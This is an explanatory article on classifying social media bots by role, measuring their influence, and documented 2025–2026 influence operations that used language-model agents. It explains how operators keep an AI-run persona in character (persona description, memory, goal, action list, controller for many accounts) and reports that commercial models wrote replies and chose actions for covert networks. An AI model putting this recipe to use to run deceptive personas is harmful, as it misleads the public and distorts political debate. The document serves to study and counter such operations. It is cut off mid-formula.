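# Social media bots and their roles: how to classify them and measure their influence on online conversation

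## What a social media bot is and why its role matters

A social media bot is an account on a platform such as X, Reddit or Instagram that uses software to do some or all of its posting, sharing or following. The software may be a short script that publishes a weather forecast every morning, or a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can keep up an argument with strangers. Computer scientists began writing about bots around 2010, mostly those on Twitter (now X), which let outsiders collect its data far more freely than Facebook did.

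Bots are common on social media. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) ran a bot detector over roughly 200 million accounts that had posted about seven events, including national elections, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. It classed about a fifth of the accounts as bots. These bots did different things. One, @CoronaUpdateBot, posted public health information, while others retweeted political messages in an organised way. A count of bots therefore measures how much automation there is in a conversation but reveals almost nothing about what the automation does there. An analyst who wants to know that needs each account's *role*, meaning the job it does, such as announcing, amplifying or correcting.

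### Defining a bot by its automation

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a social media bot. Ng and Carley collected 24 definitions, eighteen from academic papers and six from companies and government agencies, and found automation in every one. Many add a further condition, such as malice or imitation of people. In 2016, Ferrara and colleagues described an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Beskow and Carley, introducing a detector called BotHunter in 2018, wrote of "malicious automated agents", though Carley now argues for leaving malice out of the definition. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026), a paper on detecting bots that run on language models, still defines social bots as automated accounts "designed to mimic humans and influence discourse".

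An account named WeatherBot that posts forecasts fails two of these definitions because it imitates nobody, and the third because it harms nobody. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, complained that published definitions contradict one another, then proposed a different one. They count any fully or partly automatic agent that communicates with people in online media, which includes Apple's Siri but excludes programs that fix typos on Wikipedia without communicating with anyone.

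Ng and Carley define a social media bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content on a social media platform, or forms and dissolves relationships there. A bot need not do all of these.

The best reason for leaving malice out of the definition is practical. A detector estimates automation from traces such as posting times and word choice, but Overdorf and Schwartz (2020), in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, point out that platform data contain no known reliable indicator of intention. If the definition includes malice, every account the detector flags is also accused of malice, though nobody has checked its intention. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, give the example of ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism on Twitter. Twitter removed it, apparently automatically, after hostile users flagged it.

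The narrower definitions suit a security team defending a platform against automated impostors, because the team is studying an adversary. But most of the literature also developed around that adversary. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, found that most papers dealt with malicious bots, and they could not tell whether harmless ones were rare or merely unstudied.

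*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified and rated into eighteen types, including moderators, utilities and entertainers. The study mostly sets aside Reddit's own AutoModerator, which has commented more than 600 million times since 2015 and would have dominated the data. The sample leans towards benign bots, since a covert bot may delete its account before it collects the ten votes required for inclusion. The study therefore cannot show what share of bots is harmless, but it does show that thousands of useful ones exist.

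The claim that bots generate more than half of internet traffic is suspect as evidence about social media bots, though writers on the subject, including Ng and Carley, often repeat it. Gorwa and Guilbeault traced figures of this kind to security and hosting companies, whose "bots" are largely web crawlers. These programs index pages for search engines and never hold a social media account.

### User, content, interaction and the ranking algorithm

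Ng and Carley derive their definition from the three parts of a platform: *users* (accounts with their names and biographies), *content* (posts) and *interactions* (the ties that form when one account follows, mentions, answers or reposts another). Each part supplies its own evidence about a bot, such as the word "bot" in a username, a run of nearly identical posts, or constant reposting of other accounts.

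*The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026) adds a fourth element, the algorithm that decides which posts and accounts the platform recommends to whom. A bot's operator controls the other three elements almost completely, but the platform controls the algorithm. The operator can only adapt to it, for instance by choosing popular hashtags or good posting times, and when the platform changes it, the content and the accounts that post it can change dramatically too. This makes influence harder to measure. If a bot's audience doubles overnight, the operator may have found a better tactic, or the platform may have changed its ranking while the bot behaved as before.

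### Who or what runs the account

A *scripted bot* follows fixed rules. Grimme and colleagues built one in about thirty lines of code that watched Twitter for chosen topics and greeted users who posted about them. It would not pass for a person, but many tasks don't require a bot to do so.

A *cyborg* is an account run jointly by a person and a program. The usual definition, a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", dates from 2010, but Gorwa and Guilbeault note that no one has established how much automation an account needs to qualify. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers a journalist who schedules tomorrow's posts, or a broadcaster's account that publishes headlines automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. If any automated posting is enough, both accounts are bots, which seems absurd only if "bot" is understood as an insult.

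In a *language-model agent*, the model writes the account's posts and also decides what the account does. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of such agents that coordinate among themselves and adapt to the people they meet, which no fixed script can do. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, separate these agents from three things easily mistaken for them: people who use a model to draft or translate posts, invented characters that human operators direct, and accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are yet running influence operations at scale. An account is not a bot if a person pastes a model's text into it by hand.

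Fake accounts run by people are the ones most often mislabeled as bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault call such an account a *sockpuppet*, though people usually say *troll* when the motive is political, especially when a government backs the account. The Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under fabricated profiles, but the press called these accounts "Russian bots". Researchers make this mistake too, and Gorwa and Guilbeault cite an experiment in which the experimenter operated the so-called bots by hand. The review *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) states that spammers and trolls who are real users are not social bots, even when they do harm.

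An account can also be automated without being fake. During the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered their genuine profiles, with real names and real friends, for automated political messaging.

### Two meanings of "persona"

Much of the literature uses *persona* to mean both the job a bot does and the identity its account presents. In *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*, Ng and Carley (2025) use it for jobs, listing fifteen "personas" such as the amplifier and the news bot. In their paper on defining bots, published the same year, a persona is the "public facade" of an account. Ng's 2026 thesis mostly calls the jobs "archetypes". It is simplest to call the job a *role* and keep *persona* for the identity the account presents, with its name, biography, opinions and style.

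A bot's persona and its role vary independently. Suppose a script posts the size and place of every earthquake from an account named QuakeAlert, whose biography says "automated". If the owner renames the account Marta and adds a photograph and a line about grandchildren, the persona changes but the role is still announcing. If the owner then replaces the script with one that reposts everything a certain senator writes, the role changes to amplifying while the persona stays the same.

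The Australian network 7News has regional accounts, such as @7NewsBrisbane, that each fill two roles with one persona. They repost the parent account's world news in step with one another and also publish their own local stories. Ng and Carley also describe accounts that began by promoting restaurants and later called for violence.

Many bots have hardly any persona. Ng and Carley searched biographies for words that name an identity, such as "son", "fan" or "conservative", and found them in 21.4% of bots' biographies and 27.0% of humans'.

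Platforms have begun to write rules for both automation and personas. To detect automation, X is testing whether a person runs a suspect profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Instagram's new policy concerns personas and will limit recommendations for AI-generated influencers that do not disclose what they are (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*). A sockpuppet run by a human might still pass X's test, and an openly labelled AI character could comply with Instagram's policy while being a bot.

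### Networks, scores and thresholds

Analysts study interactions by drawing them. In a *repost network* each account is a dot, or node, and an arrow runs from any account that reposts to the account it reposted. Repeated reposts make the arrow heavier. A *cluster* is a set of accounts with many more ties to one another than to everyone else. (Some authors use the word differently. Sun and colleagues' clusters are groups of bots that behave alike, whether or not they have ever met.)

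*Centrality* is a family of measures of how well placed an account is in such a network, not of whether it changed anyone's mind. The simplest measures count arrows, so an account that many others repost has a high in-degree, and one that reposts many others has a high out-degree. Others give higher scores to accounts that sit between clusters or have well-connected neighbours. The most central account can therefore differ by measure, and the analyst needs to name the one used.

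A *bot score* is a detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely an account is to be automated. It does not measure how much of the account's activity is automated or how harmful the account is. To count bots, the analyst picks a *threshold* ε and classifies an account with score P as a bot if P ≥ ε and as a human otherwise.

Researchers have not settled on a value for ε, even when they use the same bot detector. Among the published BotHunter studies Ng lists, one used a threshold of 0.5, another used 0.8, and a third used values from 0.6 to 0.8. Ng and Carley used 0.7 for their finding that a fifth of accounts are bots. When they ran BotHunter on tweets written by three language models, the average score was 0.69, which would be classified as a bot at a threshold of 0.5 but as a human at 0.7.

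### One conversation with five accounts

In this hypothetical example, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shakes a coastal town shortly after six in the morning, and five bots are soon active under the same hashtag. The scores here are also hypothetical.

| Account | What runs it | Role | Persona | Bot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuakeAlert | Script | Announces tremors | None; openly automated | 0.97 |
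| Coast News | Script | Posts headlines | A real local newsroom | 0.90 |
| Dani | Script | Reposts | An invented surfer | 0.84 |
| Tom | Language-model agent | Argues | An invented harbour pilot | 0.58 |
| Claim Check | Cyborg | Corrects errors | A real fact-checking charity | 0.66 |

QuakeAlert posts the magnitude and location. Coast News reposts the alert with a headline. Then Tom claims that the dam above the town has cracked and that officials are hiding it, and he sends each doubter a differently worded reply. Claim Check's software detects the rumour, a member of staff approves a reply, and the account posts the dam operator's inspection report. Dani writes nothing, but reposts the alert once, the headline once and Tom eleven times.

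Five bots were active in the earthquake conversation that morning, but that count is not useful by itself. A platform that removed all five would delete the warning and the correction along with the rumour. Using a threshold of 0.7 would be worse, because it flags QuakeAlert, Coast News and Dani as bots but classifies Tom as human. If Tom were a paid employee instead of a bot, the count would drop to four, but the town would still hear the same story about its dam.

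Which account is most central depends on whether we count the accounts that reposted it or the total number of reposts. QuakeAlert leads on the first measure, with two accounts to Tom's one, but Tom leads on the second, with eleven reposts to two, all eleven of them from Dani. Dani reposted the earthquake warning as well as Tom's posts, which illustrates Ng and Carley's point that any role can serve good or bad ends. Gorwa and Guilbeault's advice to ask separately how an account works, what it can do, and what people use it for is useful here.

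### The questions, in order

For a real conversation, with thousands of accounts and no helpful table, the work breaks down into a series of questions:

1. Which roles are worth telling apart, given what the study is for?
2. Which accounts are automated, at what threshold, and with how many mistakes?
3. Which role, or roles, does each account play, and over what period?
4. Which accounts act together more closely than chance or a shared interest would explain?
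5. How many people see or pass on what each role posts?
6. Does any of it change what people think or do?
7. Which accounts should the platform or the regulator allow, label or remove?

The order matters because a mistake on one question affects the answers to later ones. An analyst who settled on 0.7 at the second question would classify Tom as human, then look for the source of the dam rumour among the bots and find only Dani.

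## How AI agents are given personas

A language model generates text from the text it is given, and by itself it keeps no record between replies of a persona such as Tom, the invented harbour pilot who spread the dam rumour. If the operator asked only for a comment about the dam, the model might write as a pilot on Monday and as a schoolteacher on Tuesday. Other software therefore has to give the model Tom's persona again each time the account might act.

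### What keeps an account in character

Suppose a neighbour posts that the dam looks fine to her. The software gives the model a description of the persona, Tom (his age, job, town, politics and way of writing), some of his earlier posts and quarrels, and the operator's goal, here to make people distrust the officials. It adds the neighbour's post and a list of actions the account can take, such as liking, sharing, commenting or doing nothing. The model chooses an action and, if it is a comment, writes it. The software carries out the action and records it, so that Tom can resume the quarrel when the same neighbour posts again next week.

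An account that lacks one of these parts fails in a recognisable way. Without the description, its voice changes from post to post. Without the memory, it contradicts itself, as when Tom claims thirty years on the water in one thread and asks what a pilot boat is in another. Without a goal, it chats pleasantly but does nothing for its operator. Without rules about when to act, it replies to everyone on every topic, even irrelevant ones such as recipes.

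Someone who runs a hundred accounts also needs a controller to assign tasks. For example, one account might start an argument, six others might like the post, and another might answer critics in French. The controller can be a person, a script or another language model. If the accounts also adjust to one another, the group starts to resemble the AI swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about.

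At least one real operation worked much like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence service that used Claude, the company's language model, for most of its work. Claude created and maintained the personas, each with its own political leaning. It decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, and it wrote the replies in the appropriate language. According to Candid.Technology, the service also tracked and updated the personas' attributes, their past engagement and the themes they were promoting.

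A scripted bot's role, by contrast, is set in its code. Dani, the invented surfer, reposts because somebody wrote a program that reposts, and making Dani argue would require a different program. Tom's role is set in a few sentences of ordinary language, so the operator can rewrite his goal and switch him from spreading the rumour to correcting it in an afternoon, without changing his persona. Even without a rewrite, the model chooses an action for each post, so Tom might amplify one account and argue with the next. A role that an analyst assigns to Tom from one week of posts may therefore not fit his behaviour in other weeks.

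An operator who uses a model instead of a script gives up some predictability. A script does the same thing every time, but a model can drift off its subject or refuse the task. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) reports that when the people behind a Chinese campaign asked ChatGPT for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

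### What is cheap now and what is still scarce

Language models and image generators have made personas easy to create. Meta identified generative AI use in every covert network in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), though in some cases only for a profile photo. One network, which Meta attributes to a Russian state-linked organisation, tried to influence Armenia's June 2026 election. Its accounts included "Ani", presented as a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan who promised honest opinions about Armenia. The faces in the network's AI-generated videos matched those in its AI-generated profile photos, which Meta notes would once have taken a lot of manual work.

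A second Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and staffed it with fictitious analysts, journalists and former government employees. They had artificial faces and spoke to the camera in artificial videos. The operators also placed research papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites. Meta calls this a "full-stack synthetic persona". After about $6,400 of advertising, the institute had roughly 200 followers on its Pages and roughly 200 on its Instagram accounts.

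Most of these operations could already produce enough text. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter exposed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. They had produced 705,864 tweets about the American midterm elections, 84% of which received no likes. Better writing might have helped some of them, but an operator gains little from producing more posts if nobody reads them.

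Accounts are scarce as well. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose experiment with AI agents came to light in September 2026, says it bought 10,000 social media accounts and only about 1,000 worked. Platforms remove many fake accounts. In a filing under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta (2026) reported action against 692 million on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Those figures cover all kinds of fake accounts, most of which probably never had a developed persona, and the rise could reflect more attempts or better detection. Meta still estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users at the end of 2025, so many survive long enough to be useful.

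Companies that supply models can also detect and ban operators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so by examining how operators used their models. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately avoids this check, and US officials say the newest campaigns did this with Chinese models.

Meta says its checks still work, because it identified this year's networks from their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which AI cannot easily disguise. That is good evidence that AI personas don't protect a network from detection, but it doesn't show how many networks Meta missed.

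### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The boldest claims about AI personas come from a September 2026 New York Times investigation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), US officials and security experts traced campaigns run by AI agents to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. Hundreds of agents reportedly opened accounts by themselves, filled in the profiles and coordinated their posts. A few weeks earlier, X had announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm, a large stock of fake accounts under common control (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 2026).

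The published facts about these operations are uneven:

| Operation | Accounts | Personas | Followers | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence service using Claude, disclosed April 2025 | Over 100 on X and Facebook | Invented people with set political leanings | Not published | A commercial operator; Anthropic has not confirmed a state link |
| Iranian network, August 2026 | 4 on Facebook, 31 on Instagram | American activists, students and graphic designers | About 79,400 on Instagram | Meta found links to people in Iran; US officials say the state backed it |
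| Israeli network for hire, August 2026 | 215 on Facebook, 1,044 on Instagram | Local news outlets, religious groups and activists | About 248,000 on Instagram and 32,500 on Facebook Pages | Meta found links to people in Israel and names no company |
| IntelEye, September 2026 | About 1,000 working | Not described | Not published | The company admits running the accounts but denies an influence campaign |
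| Chinese agent campaign, September 2026 | Not published | Not described | Not published | US officials say the state backed it |
| Chinese bot farm on X, August 2026 | About 200,000, of which 200 posted about data centres | Probably invented Americans | Not published | X calls the accounts "suspected Chinese" |

The evidence that a model made the decisions is strongest for the Claude service, because Anthropic could see what the operator asked Claude to do. Earlier networks, such as the fox8 botnet on Twitter, had used a model mainly to write. Anthropic knows less about the audience. It reports that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but a bot's comment on a stranger's post counts as engagement even if the stranger never sees it. No post went viral, and the operator apparently wanted long, steady contact on behalf of clients in several countries rather than viral posts.

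Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the 79,400 accounts following the Iranian network were following its meme accounts. The invented activists and students were used largely behind the scenes, to manage those meme accounts and to tag journalists and politicians in the hope of a collaboration. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded and called the engagement "meaningful but limited". The case therefore shows that Americans will follow a page of political jokes without knowing who runs it, but it is much weaker evidence that they believed in the personas.

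It is also unclear how much of the Iranian network ran autonomously. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation, says that nearly 80,000 people followed "AI-created accounts". The follower count, the invented Americans and the anti-Republican memes all match Meta's case, so this is almost certainly the same network. But Meta's report says only that AI made some of the content, and does not mention agents. US officials may well have evidence that Meta did not publish. Until they release any, an analyst can treat the Iranian origin as well supported and the autonomy as a claim by officials.

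Israel has two separate rows, which are easy to confuse. The network in Meta's report was a business that served several clients, and its targets included France, Britain, Togo and Angola. It ran main accounts that posed as local organisations, along with simpler automated accounts. Software prompted a commercial AI model to write comments that fitted each post, and the simpler accounts published them to make the main ones look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". A "child" account hardly needs a persona, because it only has to publish relevant comments under the main account's posts.

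The IntelEye accounts revealed by the Times investigation posted about Israel's own coming election, whereas Meta's list of the commercial network's targets doesn't include Israel. IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek, and its agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder Maor Sellek describes the work as defensive research into how people might misuse poorly protected models, and says the agents were not very successful at increasing engagement. Posting on both sides is compatible with a test, but also with stirring up an argument. Whatever IntelEye intended, users encountered the accounts on real platforms, and Sellek conceded that the company should have told the platforms.

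The summaries contain little about the Chinese campaign in the Times investigation beyond officials' statement that it experimented with the same approach. Much more is known about the data-centre posts on X, though very little of it came from X. The company said 200 of the farm's 200,000 accounts were "posting in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. It did not name the accounts or their operator and gave no figures for reach. TechRadar nonetheless wrote in its headline that the posts had "thousands of followers".

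Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for the bots' posts, using an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". That is slightly too strong, because people can read a post without liking it, and a search for one hashtag would miss accounts that used others. Still, X's announcement about the bots had drawn 3.2 million views by the time Stan wrote, and nothing suggests that the bots came close to that.

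In June, OpenAI had described what was probably the same campaign. Its investigators found a group of ChatGPT users who asked in Simplified Chinese for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The users also asked for comic strips about electricity prices, and the resulting posts on X carried the hashtag that Linvill later searched for. OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. This is more informative than X's "suspected Chinese", but it is a judgement about likelihood by a company that builds data centres. DiResta makes the general point that a platform's technical data may show where a network operates without establishing who directs it.

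OpenAI doesn't describe autonomous agents either. People asked for the comments and for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. Some of the accounts may therefore have been bots in the sense used here, and others may have been sockpuppets run by people who used AI to write their comments, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell which were which.

### Openly artificial personas

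Many AI personas are not presented as human. In 2023 Meta launched a set of AI characters with their own Facebook and Instagram profiles, some with celebrities' faces. Others were invented, such as Liv, whose profile described her as a Black queer mother of two and was labelled as managed by Meta. Users could chat with the characters and see AI-generated photographs of their supposed lives. When users rediscovered the remaining profiles in January 2025 and objected, Meta deleted them. A spokesperson said that humans had managed the accounts as part of an early experiment.

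Liv's profile therefore had an artificial persona, but people managed at least its posts. Meta's newest label, like Instagram's policy on AI influencers, concerns only the persona. In December 2026 the company said it would replace the "AI creators" tag on Facebook with "AI-generated Page" to make it clearer when a Page features an AI-generated person, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An analyst who used this label to identify bots would include accounts run by people and miss every bot whose Page doesn't feature an AI-generated person.

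Moltbook is a forum laid out like Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post on while people watch. An agent there typically belongs to a person who has given it a name and some instructions, and it visits the site to read, post and vote. Every account claims to be an AI, so an impostor would be a person posing as an agent, the reverse of the usual problem. The security firm Wiz, which discovered that the site had left its database exposed, found about 1.5 million registered agents but only some 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

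Moltbook is therefore a poor place to learn what AI agents do without human direction. A strange post might come from an agent that wrote it unprompted or from one whose owner told it to be strange, and readers can't tell which from the post. Moltbook is more useful for showing that even when an account is correctly labeled as an AI agent, the label doesn't tell readers whether the agent or its owner decided what to post.

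### How lifelike the accounts are

Tests of realism disagree, partly because they measure realism in different ways. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (2025), Ng and Carley created personas for imaginary bots, used language models to write their tweets, and simulated interactions between the accounts. They then compared the whole network with data from real bots and real people. The artificial accounts differed from both in their language and network structure. The finding about language is firmer, because the researchers built the network partly by hand, which may have affected its structure, and the simulation included no real users who could answer or ignore the bots.

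In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner gave ten personas to each of three language models and had the resulting accounts discuss politics with 36 volunteers on a private server running Mastodon, a platform similar to Twitter. The volunteers knew that some accounts were bots, but they correctly identified whether an account was a bot or a person only 42% of the time. The persona affected their judgement much more than the model did, which suggests that the written identity matters more than using a newer or larger model. The sample was small, and the models were several generations behind today's.

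Software detects AI-written replies better than those volunteers did. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write replies in the style of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A trained classifier distinguished these from human replies with 70–80% accuracy. Emotional tone was the most reliable sign of AI writing, and larger models were no more convincing than smaller ones. A persona that posts every day also provides many replies to examine, so signs too weak to identify a single comment may still reveal the account. But a classifier that is wrong about one reply in four would wrongly flag many people on a platform where most accounts are human.

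All three studies test whether the text sounds human. Running a persona among strangers for months is harder, and Anthropic tested something closer to that with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, reports that the company gave the model two simulated influence campaigns and scored it against 70 criteria in each. The model did better than earlier ones but needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. The fully trained version refused both tasks from the start, so these scores presumably come from a version without that safety training.

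That result seems to conflict with the officials' description of agents that handled every stage of a campaign using open models. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may explain part of the difference. But the two accounts can both be true of the same period, because an agent can open an account, invent a biography and comment all day without doing any of it well. IntelEye's co-founder describes its thousand working accounts in these terms.

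## Choosing a set of roles

Analysts can define the roles in advance, based on earlier studies and what they want to know. Alternatively, they can measure how thousands of bots behave, have a computer group those that behave alike, and then name the groups. Sun and colleagues call the first kind of scheme a *typology* and the second a *taxonomy*, though other researchers use the words interchangeably.

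A reasoned scheme lets the analyst decide which roles matter. A health agency that cares about bots correcting false claims can give them their own role, however rare they are, and look for the same role on another platform next year. But the scheme will contain only roles somebody has already thought of. A computed scheme can find a type of bot nobody expected, without anyone sorting the accounts by hand. However, its groups depend on which bots the researchers sampled and what they measured, so they may not fit the analyst's questions.

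### Fifteen roles from the literature

Ng and Carley arrived at fifteen roles by reasoning. They recognise seven by behaviour and eight by content. For several of the signs they look for, they use BEND, a list of sixteen manoeuvres for influencing an online conversation. Some manoeuvres change the message, for example by distorting a fact, and others change who is connected to whom, for example by bridging two groups.

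| Recognised by | Role | What the bot does | Defining sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Social influence | Tries to change other users' views | Very frequent replies, with emotional language and BEND manoeuvres |
| Behaviour | Amplifier | Boosts a theme and makes it look popular | Excessive reposting |
| Behaviour | Cyborg | Acts partly like a person and partly like a bot | Frequent switches between "bot" and "human" in a detector's results, with large changes in score |
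| Behaviour | Bridging | Connects separate groups of users | Tags people from different groups, or sits between clusters |
| Behaviour | Repeater | Posts the same thing again and again | Many posts with nearly the same text |
| Behaviour | Self-declared | Says that it is a bot | The word "bot" in its name or description |
| Behaviour | Synchronized | Acts together with other bots | A high score for coordination, with many partners |
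| Content | Chaos | Spreads confusion and discord | Above-average use of BEND manoeuvres |
| Content | Announcer | Announces information | Posts at regular times or from a template |
| Content | Content generation | Produces new material | Mostly original posts |
| Content | Information correction | Corrects claims | Negations, and references to fact-checking sites |
| Content | Genre-specific | Keeps to one subject | Most posts on a single topic |
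| Content | Conversational | Holds conversations | Varied topics, and text that is harder to read than average |
| Content | Engagement generation | Provokes reactions | Strongly emotional language |
| Content | News | Posts news | "News" in its profile, and mostly headlines in its posts |

An analyst still needs rules that turn words like "excessive" and "frequent" into numbers.

In the 2026 thesis, Ng traces the roles to a Google Scholar search for four phrases, such as "social media bot typology", which found 123 papers published between 2015 and 2025. Ng set aside 48 papers that built detectors, 29 that analysed bot activity, three that did both and four that compared bots with humans. That left 39, although the thesis's table of them has only 33 entries.

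The schemes in that table have little in common. One uses the grades that online marketplaces give the bots they sell, from "low" to "premium+". Another divides accounts into trolls, bots and humans. For four of the schemes, Ng either could not tell what the criterion was or noted that the paper hardly explained it. Ng labelled the roles in these papers by hand, then repeatedly merged them until fifteen remained.

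Ng gives no rule for deciding when two names refer to the same role, so another researcher could repeat the search but not the merging. It is also hard to tell which papers the roles came from, because Ng and Carley's 2025 paper, which introduced the same fifteen roles, describes a survey of studies that analysed bot activity, whereas the thesis excludes such studies.

Ng and Carley criticise earlier schemes for relying on people's subjective labels. Their own scheme also relies on subjective judgement, but at the stage of choosing the categories. A program can then look for signs of each category in any number of accounts, which is a real advantage when there are thousands of bots to sort.

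The researchers applied the signs to 1,076,734 tweets about coronavirus vaccines from the first week of December 2020 and published sample tweets for each role. They did not report how many accounts fitted each role, or how many fitted more than one. One sample tweet for the bridging role tags six users and begins "Molecular Biologist here!", which sounds like a person. The detector may have misclassified a person as a bot, but the example also shows that the signs describe behavior that people can share with bots.

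### Problems with the fifteen

QuakeAlert, the hypothetical earthquake bot, fits at least four of the roles. It is an announcer because it posts from a template, genre-specific because it covers one subject, and a content generator because everything it posts is original. It could also be a repeater, since two of its alerts may differ only in a number and a place name.

Ng and Carley expect this overlap and write that the most common combination is one role from each half of the table, such as a news bot that is also an amplifier. The overlap does no harm if the analyst records every role that applies. It becomes a problem when a study gives each bot a single role and reports the percentages, because QuakeAlert will count as an announcer or a repeater depending on which rule the program checks first.

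I would be harder on the names themselves, a critic might add, because they answer different questions.

Only eight of the fifteen labels describe a job: amplifier, bridging, repeater, announcer, content generation, information correction, conversational and news. "Self-declared" means the account discloses that it is a bot, "cyborg" describes who runs the account, "synchronized" describes its relation to other accounts, and "genre-specific" describes its subject matter. "Social influence", "engagement generation" and "chaos" describe an aim or an effect.

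"Chaos" is the least satisfactory role. Whether a conversation becomes chaotic depends partly on how other people respond, which cannot be seen in the bot's own posts. Above-average use of BEND is a poor sign of chaos, because BEND also includes friendly manoeuvres such as building a community. Ng's thesis improves on this by looking specifically for distraction and disruption. Even so, Ng and Carley's examples of chaos bots include some that gather reports from the public after an earthquake.

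An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by recording each kind of information in a separate column. QuakeAlert's entry would then list its job as announcing, its subject as earthquakes, its operator as software, its automation as disclosed and its partners as none. The analyst can add effects, such as chaos, once somebody has measured them.

The division between behaviour and content is also unreliable. Ng and Carley put "self-declared" bots under behaviour, although these are identified only by a word in their profile, and "conversational" bots under content, although holding a conversation is surely a behaviour.

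The fifteen roles also have gaps. Four of the schemes in Ng's survey include bots that follow other accounts to make them look popular, but none of the roles suits a bot that follows people and never posts. Ng and Carley class Reddit's moderation bots as correctors, but a bot that removes a post for breaking a community's rules is not correcting a fact.

Finally, neither the paper nor the thesis's account of the roles reports a test of whether two people would apply them in the same way. Ng and Carley write only that they discussed the roles extensively. The usual test has two people sort the same accounts separately, and then calculates a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

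κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 10% of accounts as chaos bots and agree on about 90% of accounts. They would agree on about 82% by chance, since neither gives most accounts that label, so kappa is only about 0.44. Because the roles overlap, each one needs its own test.

Researchers can disagree even on simpler matters, such as whether a paper is relevant to their review. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* reports initial disagreement about 35 of the 191 papers assessed.

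### Eighteen types from Reddit

Sun and colleagues derived their categories from data. They used two websites that count how often Reddit users reply to an account with "good bot" or "bad bot", and kept the 3,389 accounts with at least ten such votes. They then collected each bot's posts and comments from an archive, along with the posts it was answering.

The researchers calculated 33 features for each bot. *Hourly entropy* is 0 for a bot that posts once a day on schedule and 1 for a bot that posts equally at every hour. Another feature measures how far a bot specialises in particular subreddits, Reddit's topical communities. To calculate it, the researchers squared each subreddit's share of the bot's posts and added up the results. A bot that posts in only one subreddit scores 1, and a bot that divides its posts equally among ten scores 0.1. Other features cover vocabulary, sentiment and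 similarity to the post the bot is answering. The last thirteen measure how much a bot writes about each of thirteen broad subjects, which the researchers created by manually grouping narrower topics that software had found.

They cut the 33 features to 23 with principal component analysis, a method that condenses many measurements into a few combined ones. They ranked the features by their contribution to the first two combined measurements and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total contribution.

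Sun and colleagues then grouped the bots using *hierarchical clustering*. This method usually starts with each bot in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one is left. The result is a tree that researchers can cut to get as many groups as they like. Sun and colleagues chose 18, partly because of a statistic called the silhouette score and partly because those groups were the easiest to interpret. A different clustering method produced a similar number of groups with similar members.

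The researchers named the groups last, based on their typical features. Some names refer to subjects, such as Gaming, Technology and Programming, and Politics and Public Affairs. Four types do governance, moderation or utility work, and others stand out for behavior such as waiting for a user to summon them.

The choice of features strongly influenced this result. Thirteen of the final 23 measure subject matter, so it isn't surprising that several types are defined by subject. The cut also removed the feature that measures how many of a bot's posts are unique, which is the most direct sign of a repeater. None of the 23 measures reposting or coordination, so the method had little chance of finding Ng and Carley's amplifiers or synchronized bots, even if they are common on Reddit.

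### How distinct the eighteen types are

The silhouette score compares a bot's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, where "distance" means how much two bots' features differ. If *a* is the bot's average distance from the other members of its group, and *b* is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group, the score is

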